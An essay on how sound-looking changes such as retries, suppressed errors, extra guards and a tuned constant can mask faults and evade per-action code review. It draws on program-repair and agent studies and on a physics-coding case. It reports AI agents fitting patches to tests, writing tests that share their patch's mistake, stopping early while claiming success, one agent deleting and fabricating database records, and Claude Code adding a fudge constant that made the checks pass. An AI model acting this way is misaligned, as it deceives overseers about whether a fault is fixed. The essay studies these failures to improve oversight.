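# Legitimate Improvements That Hide Unresolved Faults, and How Oversight Could Catch Them

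## How sound changes can hide a fault

In most skilled work that lasts weeks or months, somebody checks the steps one at a time. A senior engineer reads each proposed change to a program, a pharmacist looks over each prescription, and an auditor samples individual transactions. These checks catch many mistakes, but they are much worse at catching a series of reasonable improvements that together hide an unrepaired defect. The defect can then grow for a long time while the measurements people watch stay normal. Such cases, or fears of them, occur in software, medicine and accounting. They also matter for the oversight of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human help.

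A simple, invented example involves retries in a web service. An online shop's checkout service gets the delivery price for each order from a separate component. That component fails on 10% of calls, and nobody knows why. An AI agent is responsible for keeping the checkout reliable. It proposes changes, and a human engineer reads and approves them one by one.

The agent's first change makes the service retry a failed call up to twice. The engineer has good reason to approve it. Cloud providers recommend a limited number of retries, with a growing and slightly random delay between attempts. Mehan and Saluja, who study the damage retries can do in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), also consider this advice sound for one service calling another. After the change, customers see failures on one order in a thousand, down from one in ten.

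Some weeks later the component has got worse and fails on 30% of calls. Customers now see errors on 2.7% of orders, so the agent raises the cap from two retries to four, a one-character change.

Around the same time, the agent makes three other changes. It lengthens the timeout, which is how long the service waits before it gives up on a call, because many of the calls it gave up on would have succeeded a second later. It stores delivery prices and uses the stored ones when every attempt fails, since prices rarely change and a day-old price is more useful than an error page. It also raises the threshold on an alert that has been waking an engineer at night over failures no customer noticed. These are ordinary changes. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper by a group of Amazon employees, states that caches and similar resilience mechanisms prevent or mitigate the vast majority of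 failures in the public cloud.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each call fails independently with probability p, and the service makes up to k retries. A customer sees a failure only if the first call and all k retries fail, which has probability p^(k+1).

The work involved follows from the same reasoning. The service always makes a first attempt. It makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p^2, and so on up to p^k. The expected number of attempts per request is the sum of these:

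1 + p + p^2 + … + p^k = (1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

Mehan and Saluja use this expression for what they call the retry amplification factor, the ratio of the requests a component receives to the requests it would receive if nobody retried. For the shop, leaving aside the timeout and the stored prices, it gives these figures:

| Stage | Component fails on | Retries allowed | Customers see failures on | Attempts per request |
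|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10% of calls | 0 | 10% of orders | 1.00 |
| After the first two retries | 10% | 2 | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| Component gets worse | 30% | 2 | 2.7% | 1.39 |
| After two more retries | 30% | 4 | 0.24% | 1.43 |

Between the first pair of retries and the second, the component's failure rate has tripled, but the rate customers see has risen only from 0.1% to 0.24%, which looks like a small fluctuation on most dashboards. Stored prices would hide the decline further. If the service holds an old price for nine orders in ten, customers see failures on about 0.024% of orders, a lower rate than before the component got worse. The decline is visible in the retries, which have risen from 11 extra calls per hundred requests to about 43.

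The second pair of retries cuts visible failures by a factor of eleven and adds fewer than four calls per hundred requests, so even a reviewer who checked for extra calls would find very few. Most of the rise in attempts had already happened under the old setting, when the component deteriorated.

The attempts are informative because there is a limit to how far the retry setting can distort them. As k grows, attempts per request approach 1/(1 − p), which depends only on how often the component fails. The visible failure rate, p^(k+1), has no such anchor, and anyone can push it as low as they like by raising k. An engineer who knew only that the service was making 1.43 attempts per request could work back to a component failure rate of roughly 30%. (The longer timeout muddies this a little. Calls that used to count as failures now count as slow successes, so some of the evidence leaves the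 attempt count and turns up as waiting time.)

Retries also delay investigation. Suppose the team investigates whenever customers see failures on more than 1% of orders. With no retries, the component can fail on 1% of calls before the team investigates. With two retries it can fail on about 22%, and with four on about 40%.

### Terms

A *fault* is a defect in the system that causes trouble, whether or not anyone can see it. In this example, it is whatever is wrong inside the pricing component. Failed orders are a *symptom*, a visible effect of the fault. The error rate on the dashboard is an *indicator*, a measurement that overseers use to judge whether a fault is present. Because this indicator counts symptoms, it can fall by the same amount whether someone repairs the fault or only removes the symptoms.

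A *masking action* improves an indicator or removes a symptom but leaves the fault in place. All of the agent's changes were masking actions. The term does not imply blame, and customers are better off with 0.24% failures than with 30%. *Compensation effort* is the work of keeping an indicator normal, which here means the extra attempts.

Each change was also *locally defensible*, meaning that a competent reviewer who saw only that action and its immediate context would find it acceptable. The engineer practised *per-action review*, approving or rejecting each action separately, and never saw the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations on a task or system, across all sessions. In the shop's trajectory, the increase from two retries to four appears next to a rise in a component's failure rate from 10% to 30%, and the quieter alert comes soon after. Someone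 reading the trajectory in order would probably ask what was wrong with the component.

Whether a retry masks a fault depends on what causes the failures. The same line of code that masks a component's memory leak can be the right design for a network that occasionally drops messages, because there may be no defect worth repairing.

### When failures are not independent

The formulas assume that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Mehan and Saluja point out that this assumption can be wrong in either direction. A pause before the retry may give a brief fault time to clear, which lowers p, but an overloaded component becomes more likely to fail with each wave of retries. In the shop, allowing four retries means that a component failing on 30% of calls receives 43% more calls than it would without them. If overload was already causing some of its failures, the retries make the fault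 worse.

Distributed-systems researchers call the extreme case a *metastable failure*, in which a passing event overloads a system and the overload then sustains itself after the event is over. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. At least four of the fifteen major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable.

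In their slides, Huang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from a background task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying. Although nothing is broken any more in the ordinary sense, the server stays overloaded until somebody cuts the load or adds capacity.

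A fault can consist partly of earlier improvements. Huang and colleagues stress that the root cause of a metastable failure lies in optimisations for the common case, rather than in a particular bug or broken machine. In one of their examples, a database can handle 300 requests per second. An operator puts a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests, so the system can now serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

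Mehan and Saluja measured the harm in a simulation. They chained five services together, each running at half its capacity and allowed three retries, and then made 60% of requests fail at three of the five at once. The share of requests that succeeded was 55.4% without retries and 41.5% with them. Retries also did worse than no retries in their two milder scenarios. The exact sizes call for some caution, because this is a model and the compounded formula matched it poorly. The formula predicted about ten times the normal load in the worst scenario, but the simulated load rose by a factor of 1.34, mainly because full queues turn requests away. The direction of the result matters more for the shop than its size. Past some point, more retries stop hiding the fault from customers and start making their experience worse.

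Testing a change under everyday load may not reveal how large a surge would make the system fail. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a system prone to retry storms under normal load, under a surge that it absorbs, and under a surge that sets off self-sustaining congestion. Only the last case exposes the problem. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare, though a surprisingly frequent cause of widely reported cloud outages. So an engineer who approves retries will usually see them work as intended.

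### Mitigation, single bad actions and sabotage

Suppose the agent had attached a note to its first change saying that the pricing component fails on 10% of calls for unknown reasons, that the retries will keep the shop running while a named engineer looks for the cause, and that the retries will be removed at the end of the month. The code and the arithmetic would be the same, but someone would be tracking the fault, and the 0.1% on the dashboard would not mislead anyone who had read the note. An openly declared temporary mitigation like this is good practice. It is still a masking action in the narrow sense, because the fault remains, but it does not hide the fault. It can start to hide it if the engineer changes jobs and nobody follows up for a year, which would leave the shop where it would have been without the note.

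A single action that is wrong in itself is a different problem, though easily confused with this one, and per-action review is the right tool for it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how Replit's AI coding agent deleted 1,206 records of executives from an investor's database and then fabricated four thousand user records. Huang attributes the outcome to many operations that were each plausible and that nobody challenged. That seems to understate how wrong some of the individual operations were. A reviewer who saw only the command to delete the records, or only the one to invent users, would have had grounds to refuse it. Huang's broader worry does apply to the shop, where the log would show only approvals, none of them a mistake on its own.

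Sabotage differs in purpose because a saboteur wants the fault to persist and picks changes that hide it. Those changes could be the same as the shop's, which is a reason to leave intent out of the definition. The pattern is defined by its effect, which is that the fault remains and the indicators look normal even though each step was locally defensible. Both the agent and the engineer may have been doing their honest best. tianpan.co's *The Agentic Debugger's Trap* describes three well-meaning engineers who, within six weeks, each accepted an AI-written patch for the same bug without removing its cause. Proof of good faith would not have told them whether the bug was gone. Finding the pattern is also not, by itself, evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

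The question matters more as AI agents produce long runs of changes faster than people can follow them, while people still review those changes one at a time. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports figures from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual count of activity on GitHub's code-hosting platform. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests, which are changes proposed for review, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Each still has to pass the same review as a change that a person wrote.

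## Code review and patches that remove only the symptom

When a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a program, the reviewer mostly works from a diff, which lists the lines added and removed with a little unchanged code around them. The reviewer also gets the author's description and the results of the automated tests, but must choose to open the rest of the program. Code that calls the changed function appears in the diff only if it changed too. None of this material normally shows how often the failure that the change is meant to fix happens in use, or whether a colleague patched the same failure last month.

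Google's book on software engineering describes a typical code review, in which a satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". The change needs only one such mark by default, but it also needs three kinds of approval: that the code is correct and comprehensible, that it suits this part of the codebase, and that it follows good style for the language. A reviewer can give all three without knowing what caused the bug that the change is meant to fix.

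Under a separate Google guide, whose wording Slab reproduces, reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, "even if the CL isn't perfect". (A CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a proposed change.) The guide ranks this above all its other principles. Google archived the public copy on 21 November 2025, according to gu-log (2026), a website that discusses the guide. The website defends the rule on the grounds that useful changes get stuck if reviewers treat every preference as a requirement.

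Under this rule a reviewer compares the system before and after the change, and a masking patch does well. The retries in the online shop made the checkout more reliable and touched very little code. Such a patch seems to fail the standard as written, because hiding a fault makes code less healthy, but a reviewer can only reject it on those grounds if they already know about the fault. The guide warns that codebases often degrade through small decreases in health, especially when a team is short of time. A masking patch is harder to catch than the shortcuts behind that warning because it looks like a small improvement.

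### An error swallowed at its source

A bug in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, illustrates the difference between handling an error and hiding it. In April 2026 an engineer writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gave AI agents nine Kubernetes bugs that human contributors were already fixing. Each agent got only the description of the problem and had five minutes to write a patch. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but some could look at the code through a search index, some through a full local copy, and some through both. The engineer compared each patch with the one the human contributors had proposed.

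Pull request 134540 deals with a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two operations happens first. It arises when Kubernetes mounts part of a storage volume for a program to use. If what Kubernetes is trying to create already exists, the operating system returns an error called EEXIST.

Kubernetes is written in Go, where functions return errors as values. A function that gets an error from another function it called usually adds an explanation and returns the error to its own caller. It can copy only the error's text into the new message, or it can use the formatting code %w, which keeps the original error inside the new one. The human fix uses %w so that the calling function can tell that the cause was EEXIST, and changes that function to tolerate only that error.

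Every agent instead made the lower function suppress the error. CNCF's engineer calls the result functionally similar but architecturally wrong. A race does no harm if the second operation only finds its work already done. The fault was that the caller could not distinguish this harmless error from a harmful one. The agents' patches leave that fault in place and remove the error as well. Suppose an earlier mount had crashed halfway and left something broken behind. The human fix still lets any caller that needs to know find out that the target already existed, but the agents' patches report success, and the problem appears later in some other part of the system.

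A reviewer could easily approve the agents' version, because it changes the code in only one place and the reported failure goes away. Two of the agents also found a partial fix already in the code and stopped early, missing the second change the bug required. The engineer saw the same habit on other bugs, where agents stopped once the immediate problem seemed solved. On one, an agent corrected one sorting routine and missed a second that needed the same correction.

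This experiment was small, with one model that is no longer among the newest, a tight time limit and a reference answer that was still under review. The agents also did well on two bugs whose descriptions named the exact file, function and expected behaviour, which fits the engineer's view that the agents' main weakness was working out how far a problem extends. That result is less reassuring about masking, because anyone who can write such a description has already found the fault.

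Swallowed errors can have serious consequences. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, including Cassandra, HBase and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it incorrectly. In about a quarter of the catastrophic cases, the error-handling code ignored the error or only logged it. Because the study looked only at failures, we cannot use it to estimate how often a swallowed error leads to disaster, and most swallowed errors probably never do. But the share is high enough that a reviewer should look hard at any patch that stops an error from reaching anyone.

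Old code can also hide a fault until somebody improves it. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, collected 200 regression bugs from open-source Java and Python projects. In a regression bug, a change breaks something that used to work. RegressionBug-132 comes from a Java library that reads tables of data. Its cleanup function was supposed to pass on any error it received, but did so only when the cleanup itself failed. This made no difference at first, because another function had already thrown the error, so it still reached the user. Then a developer tidied the other function so that it returned the error instead of throwing it. The change was sound in itself, but the cleanup function could now drop the error and make a failed read look like a successful one.

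Undoing the tidying would make the failing test pass, but it would also hide the old fault again, as Ho and colleagues point out. The developers repaired the cleanup function instead. Programmers commonly trace a regression to the commit where it first appeared, and here that search leads to a change that did not introduce the fault. Only seven of the 200 bugs are of this kind, but the collection includes only bugs that people noticed, so it cannot be used to count the faults that are still hidden.

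### Six guards where one was needed

In another of these bugs, RegressionBug-101, a model's repair fixed the fault but hid a different problem. The program decodes binary messages into position records. One type of message has one byte for the kind of status, four for the device's clock time, and two for the status itself, in that order. Some messages end before the status, but the program tried to read it anyway.

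The developers added one guard, which checks that at least two bytes remain before the program reads the status. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o added six guards across four read operations. Ho and colleagues judge three of them merely unnecessary, since the bytes they protect are always present in valid messages. The guard around the clock time is harmful because, if too few bytes remain for the time, the program now skips that step without consuming those bytes and goes on to read the status.

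The sizes of the fields determine how the two patches behave on a message that breaks off early:

| Bytes left after the status type | Developers' patch | Model's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | Reads time and status | Reads time and status |
| 4 or 5 | Reads time, skips status | Reads time, skips status |
| 2 or 3 | Fails with an error at the time | Skips time, then reads part of the time as the status |
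| 0 or 1 | Fails with an error at the time | Skips both |

The row for four or five bytes shows the original bug, which both patches fix. With two or three bytes, the developers' version stops with an error, so somebody can find out that a device is sending broken messages. The model's version produces a position record with a false status. The tests passed because none used a message cut off at that point.

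This patch makes a real repair, but its extra guards also mask errors that nobody had complained about. Reviewers tend to like such guards because a check before a read looks careful, and nothing in the diff shows that the program relied on the failure. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to ask what happens to the bytes each guard leaves unread.

Code review can itself lead a model to change too much. Imbue (2026), an AI company, studied cases in which an AI reviewer commented on working code and a second model acted on the comments. The second model often changed more than the comment called for and broke something, which Imbue calls overreach. In one case, a model had reworked how Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, uses a security library, and its patch scored 16 out of 17. The AI reviewer then raised a memory leak, a typing error and some dead code. Imbue gave the fixing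 model either the reviewer's full comments, at over 6,000 characters, or summaries of under 1,000, and concluded that more detail enables overreach. A reviewer who asks for several small improvements may therefore get a worse program, even when every comment is marked as resolved.

### How often a passing patch is wrong

Researchers who build tools for automated program repair call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests and *correct* if it fixes the bug. Long before language models, many plausible patches were incorrect. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi et al., 2015) re-examined the published results of three leading tools, which generated many small edits to a program and kept those that passed the tests. After Qi and colleagues corrected errors in how the tools had run the tests, most of the patches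 failed them. The overwhelming majority of the patches were incorrect and equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as any of the three.

A patch that deletes code can pass when the tests check that a crash has stopped but not that the feature still works. Language models also sometimes delete code instead of fixing it. In RegressionBug-150, the developers corrected a calculation inside a block of code that runs only when a certain file exists, while ChatGPT-4o removed the whole block. The test never creates the file, so both patches produce the same result in the test.

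Ho and colleagues also measured the effect of letting a model retry until the tests pass. On 150 Java bugs, ChatGPT-4o without feedback produced 35 plausible patches (ones that passed the tests), of which 13 were correct. When it received the test failures and could revise its work, it produced 60 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct. Feedback therefore added 25 plausible patches but only five correct ones. Ho and colleagues suggest that the model was fitting its patches to the tests.

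They then gave the model the change that had introduced each bug. Correct repairs rose from 24 to 39 of the 200 bugs, so some knowledge of the code's history helped. But the number of wrong patches that passed the tests barely changed, from 65 to 68. In one case the model explained the bug correctly and still got the repair wrong. The program was skipping valid entries in ZIP archives because of a check that a developer had added to prevent a different error. The model removed the check, which made the test pass but also removed the protection against the other error.

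In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models newer than ChatGPT-4o (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs in Java programs. Each model received the faulty functions, in most settings with test code as well, and wrote a patch in one attempt, without tools. Between 21.0% and 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the setting. Two annotators then compared 812 repairs by hand with the developers' own fixes.

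Cai and colleagues call a repair a hallucination if it fails to compile, fails a test, or passes every test without doing what the developers' fix was meant to do. That is much broader than the usual sense of the word. By this definition 72.7% of the inspected repairs, or 590 of them, were hallucinations. Adding up the counts for the three models gives these shares:

| What went wrong | Share of the 590 |
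|---|---|
| Changed code that was not the cause | 45.9% |
| Changed the relevant code with the wrong strategy | 18.5% |
| Did not compile | 15.3% |
| Made only part of the necessary repair | 8.8% |
| Used a wrong condition or limit | 3.4% |
| Misused an existing function | 2.5% |
| Added conditions that the repair did not need | 2.4% |
| Wrote a special case to suit the test | 2.0% |
| Other | 1.2% |

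The tests or the compiler would reject most of these faulty repairs before a reviewer saw them, but 16.38% of them, about 97, passed every test. Another 222 repairs in the sample were sound, so about three in ten of the patches that would have reached a reviewer with all tests passing were wrong. This figure depends on the quality of the Defects4J tests and on models working from isolated functions. An agent that can explore a whole project and run its own experiments might do better.

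One of those patches removes only the symptom. A charting library crashed when a program cloned (copied) an empty data series, because the cloning code used a range from position 0 to position −1. The developers rewrote the cloning code to copy the series and its contents properly. Claude's patch added a special case for empty series and kept the old method for all others. This stops the crash, but the library still does not clone series as the developers intended.

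Reviewers often ask for a new test with each fix, but this is less of a safeguard when the same model writes both. Cai and colleagues asked the models for extra tests that would fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. Even when a model's patch passed the developers' tests, between 45.7% and 67.7% of the tests it wrote were invalid. Nine of the generated tests that the annotators examined failed on the original program, passed on the model's own patch and failed on the developers' version, because the model had made the same mistake in both the patch and the test. Nine is a small number, but someone reading the diff would take such a passing test as evidence for the patch.

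Human reviewers catch a good deal that tests miss. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Research Update* (2025) on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood, because of weak test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. A reviewer can see those problems in the diff. But a patch that swallows an error or adds a special case for empty data can be short, tidy and well tested, and a reviewer needs to know something about the underlying fault to object to it.

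### From one patch to many

All these studies judge a single patch against a fixed program. In ordinary work, each patch changes a program that already includes the earlier patches, and several recent benchmarks test agents under that condition. They measure how code quality decays, which is related to concealment but different from it. Tangled code may contain no faults, and anyone with the right tool can measure how tangled it is. But tangled code makes faults harder to find, and like concealment, it builds up through steps that each look acceptable.

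*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and has to extend its own code, with no memory of the earlier conversation. The agent doesn't see the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

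Besides correctness, the benchmark tracks two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* measures how far a program's complexity has collected in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with every extra branch. SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

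In an invented example, a program has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 120, and ten small functions with a mass of 12 each. The program's erosion is 120/240, or 0.50. An agent needs to add a feature with four branches. If it adds 21 lines to the large function, that function's complexity rises to 16, its mass rises to 176, and the program's erosion rises to 0.59. If it writes a separate function of 25 lines with a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 0.45. Both versions work, but the first has the smaller diff, and few reviewers would reject it.

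Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models. None solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strictest rule, which also requires every test from earlier checkpoints to pass. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, largely because the model wrote nearly identical blocks of code for seven options instead of a shared helper. Over the same stretch of work, the pass rate on tests of how programs behave when something goes wrong fell from 80.1% to 62.2%. This is probably the benchmark's most relevant result for hidden faults.

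Code written by people also degrades, but less. In 473 open-source Python projects, mean erosion was 0.34 and mean verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. This comparison deserves less weight because an agent's step is a whole round of new requirements, while a human step is one sampled commit. Telling the agents to avoid bloated code made their initial code much cleaner, but all except GPT 5.4's still got worse from there.

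Newer models have changed this picture only in part. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes several that came out after the paper. In the table, effort is a setting for how much computation the model spends on its reasoning, and the human figures come from Orlanski and colleagues:

| Model and effort | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
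| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The best strict score has risen from 29 to 32 of 196 checkpoints. GPT 6 Astra's code is now less redundant than the average human project's, but its complexity is still far more concentrated. These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next. The list also includes some older models several times without labels, with scores that match the paper's different prompts, so small differences between models may mean little.

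*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing projects instead. Its framework, SWE-STEPS, takes chains of dependent pull requests and compares two ways of scoring an agent. Isolated scoring starts every pull request from a clean copy of the project, while sequential scoring keeps the agent's earlier changes in place. The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 963 pull requests in six Python projects, grouped into 168 tasks.

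Isolated scoring overstated the agents' success by as much as 20 percentage points. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* attributes this to spillover, in which buggy or inefficient code from earlier steps makes later steps fail. Starting again from a clean copy removes this spillover. Even when agents resolved the issue they were given, their code was harder to follow and carried more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that need fixing later, than human developers' code for the same projects.

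Of the results in these studies, that comparison comes closest to measuring what per-action review misses, although it concerns benchmarks rather than reviewers. Someone who judges each pull request as if the code beneath it were sound is doing roughly what the isolated version does. The 20-point gap is the largest that Shastry and colleagues found, so the typical gap is presumably smaller. A human reviewer also sees the actual code, including any leftovers, and may notice an underlying fault.

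An agent's report on its own work can make a reviewer less likely to notice that a patch removes only the symptom. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 tasks of five to fifteen dependent steps, each building on the agent's own earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. Such a report goes into the description at the top of the diff, which a busy reviewer is likely to read first.

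## An AI coding agent that tuned a wrong design for 33 sessions

Benchmarks measure how often agents' patches go wrong, but they rarely follow one agent's work on the same fault over many days. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) does. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through 57 sessions over 12 working days in spring 2026. The agent, running on Sonnet and Opus models, built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The finished program agrees to within about 1% with CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation. During development, however, the agent twice reduced an error and wrongly concluded that it had fixed the cause.

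Nguyen adapted the method from an earlier project in which a team of Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a similar approach to another cosmology program, in which an agent works for days with only occasional oversight. The agent gets written instructions, a reference program to test its results against, and a changelog, a file of notes that serves as its memory between sessions. Nguyen used all of these and added a written rule against fudge factors, numbers that improve the results but have no basis in the physics.

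### What the program had to represent

Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the statistics of how galaxies are spaced. The movement of galaxies since then has blurred the ripple, so a program that predicts galaxy clustering has to damp it by the right amount.

That amount depends on direction, so the damping is called anisotropic. Astronomers calculate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift. This adds blurring along the line of sight but not across it. Several of the outputs CLAX-PT has to match are averages over all angles, each weighted differently, so a mistake in the damping changes several outputs at once, by different amounts.

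An invented example shows why a design without this angle cannot work. Suppose the correct damping leaves 82% of the ripple across the line of sight and 55% along it, but the program has only one damping number for all directions:

| Damping number | Result across the line of sight | Result along the line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | Correct | 49% too high |
| 0.67 | 18% too low | 22% too high |
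| 0.55 | 33% too low | Correct |

Someone adjusting the number can always improve one column, but no value makes both correct. The program needs a formula that includes the angle. This is obvious with only two columns. CLAX-PT had nine outputs and many coefficients, which made it much easier to believe that some untried combination would work.

### Sessions 24 to 56

For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients within a design that could not represent direction-dependent damping. CLASS-PT's code has a branch that handles it, but the agent had built on a different branch. Each adjustment brought one output closer to CLASS-PT and pushed another away. Errors ranged from 8% to 86%.

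During this period the agent recorded its attempts faithfully in the changelog, and its sessions didn't contradict or repeat one another. Nguyen calls the work "coherent but futile". Nguyen had chosen to step in only after several sessions without progress. A general prompt to reconsider the design didn't help, but when Nguyen brought up anisotropic damping, the agent redesigned the program in a single session. The new version calculates the clustering at a set of angles and then averages over them. The agent had already surveyed CLASS-PT's code by then, so it hadn't lacked the information.

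In this episode, stagnation looked like progress, but the fault was not strictly concealed. The indicators never looked normal, and anyone who saw an error of 86% knew that the program was wrong. Nguyen counts the problem among three that escaped the reference tests, but only its cause escaped them. Although the tests reported large errors throughout, they could not show that no coefficient would remove them. The lack of progress was hard to see because each changelog entry, read alone, described a sensible experiment and an improved output.

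Agents get stuck like this outside physics too. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents, all using models from 2025. They marked the step in each run after which the agent never got back on course. In 24% of the runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps making individually plausible repairs to the wrong problem. Those runs accounted for 39% of wasted steps. The typical one continued for another 21 steps, longer than for any other kind of behaviour after a failure.

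### The constant 0.27

The second episode was over within an hour. On 9 April, the day after the recorded date of the redesign, the agent added a single constant, α, and set it to 0.27. All nine outputs then came within 1% of CLASS-PT, and every reference test passed.

The constant did not correspond to any quantity in the theory. The damping was still wrong, and 0.27 happened to compensate for the error under the test conditions. The true damping depends on the assumed cosmology, including how much matter the universe contains. A constant fitted to one cosmology gives wrong predictions for any other, and researchers need this kind of program to compare many cosmologies with the observed sky.

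Adding the constant was concealment in the strict sense, whatever the agent intended, because it masked the fault. The change was also defensible in isolation. A reviewer looking only at it would have seen a new coefficient in a complicated formula and nine results that now agreed with the reference.

Nguyen exposed it by setting α to zero. Errors in real space (for galaxies at their true positions) rose above 1%, so the agreement had depended on the constant. Nguyen also asked the agent whether 0.27 appeared anywhere in CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that it did not, but had never raised the question itself. The agent then returned to the CLASS-PT source and rederived the damping. A three-line correction with no tuned parameter put the dependence on angle in the right place, 50 minutes after the constant was introduced.

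Nguyen credits the catch to the zero test in one passage and to the question in another, but the two serve different purposes. Setting a coefficient to zero is a small withdrawal test, in which someone removes a suspected masking action to see whether the symptom returns. Removing a genuine term would also make the results worse, so a rise in error shows how much the agreement depends on the coefficient but can't prove that the coefficient is a fudge. To find out whether it belongs there, someone has to check the theory or the reference code.

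### Why the safeguards caught so little

The reference tests only compared the code's output with reference numbers. They failed during the 33 sessions, and after each failure the agent adjusted a coefficient to reduce the error. They passed once the agent set the constant to 0.27, because it had chosen that value to match the numbers the tests checked. Nguyen contrasts this with the C compiler that the Claude agents built over about 2,000 sessions, using the output of the established compiler GCC as the reference. A compiler's whole job is to produce the right output, so comparing that output with a reference is enough to test it. In physics, several mechanisms can give the right number at the tested point, and most of them will be wrong elsewhere.

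The changelog prevented repeated work, as intended. On the third day, the agent found that it had spaced a grid's points logarithmically when the method needed even spacing. It recorded the fix and did not revisit the problem in later sessions. During the long stall, the changelog also kept the agent from trying the same coefficient twice. But it could not show that every attempt shared the same flaw, because each entry described a new attempt. Nguyen's abstract nevertheless credits shared changelogs with exposing stalled work. That can still be true if the changelog supplied the evidence and a person had to notice how many sessions had passed.

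The agent followed the wording of the rule against fudge factors but missed its principle. One calibrated coefficient inside a formula may not look like a fudge factor, especially when it improves every result at once. The rule started to work when Nguyen turned it into a specific check by setting the coefficient to zero and rerunning the tests.

Nguyen recommends testing at several parameter points and had such tests in place from the beginning, but says they did not catch this constant, even though a constant fitted to one cosmology should fail at another. These tests are also easy to neglect. Mishra-Sharma admits that the agent on the other cosmology program tested its code at only one parameter point for a while.

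That leaves the limiting-case probe, in which someone sets a coefficient to an extreme value such as zero and checks the result. It worked, but only because Nguyen thought of it at the time. Nguyen proposes automating it with a script that, before every commit, sets each tuned coefficient to a boundary value and reruns the reference tests. After adding any parameter, the agent would also have to say whether it corresponds to a physical quantity in the theory. These checks are easy to run and probably worth having, but they rely on a complete list of the tuned coefficients, and a number that the agent put in a formula without declaring it might never get onto the list.

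### A trigger for stalled work

For the first kind of failure, Nguyen suggests that a person review the work if roughly 5 to 10 sessions pass without steady improvement in the target measure. Nguyen estimates that this would have caught the problem at session 30 instead of session 56.

Every coefficient change improved some output, so a trigger that tracked outputs one at a time could have kept resetting for all 33 sessions. Tracking the largest error among the nine outputs would be better, because an agent can't reduce it by shifting the error from one output to another. But no version of the trigger would have helped with 0.27, which produced exactly the improvement that the trigger checks for.

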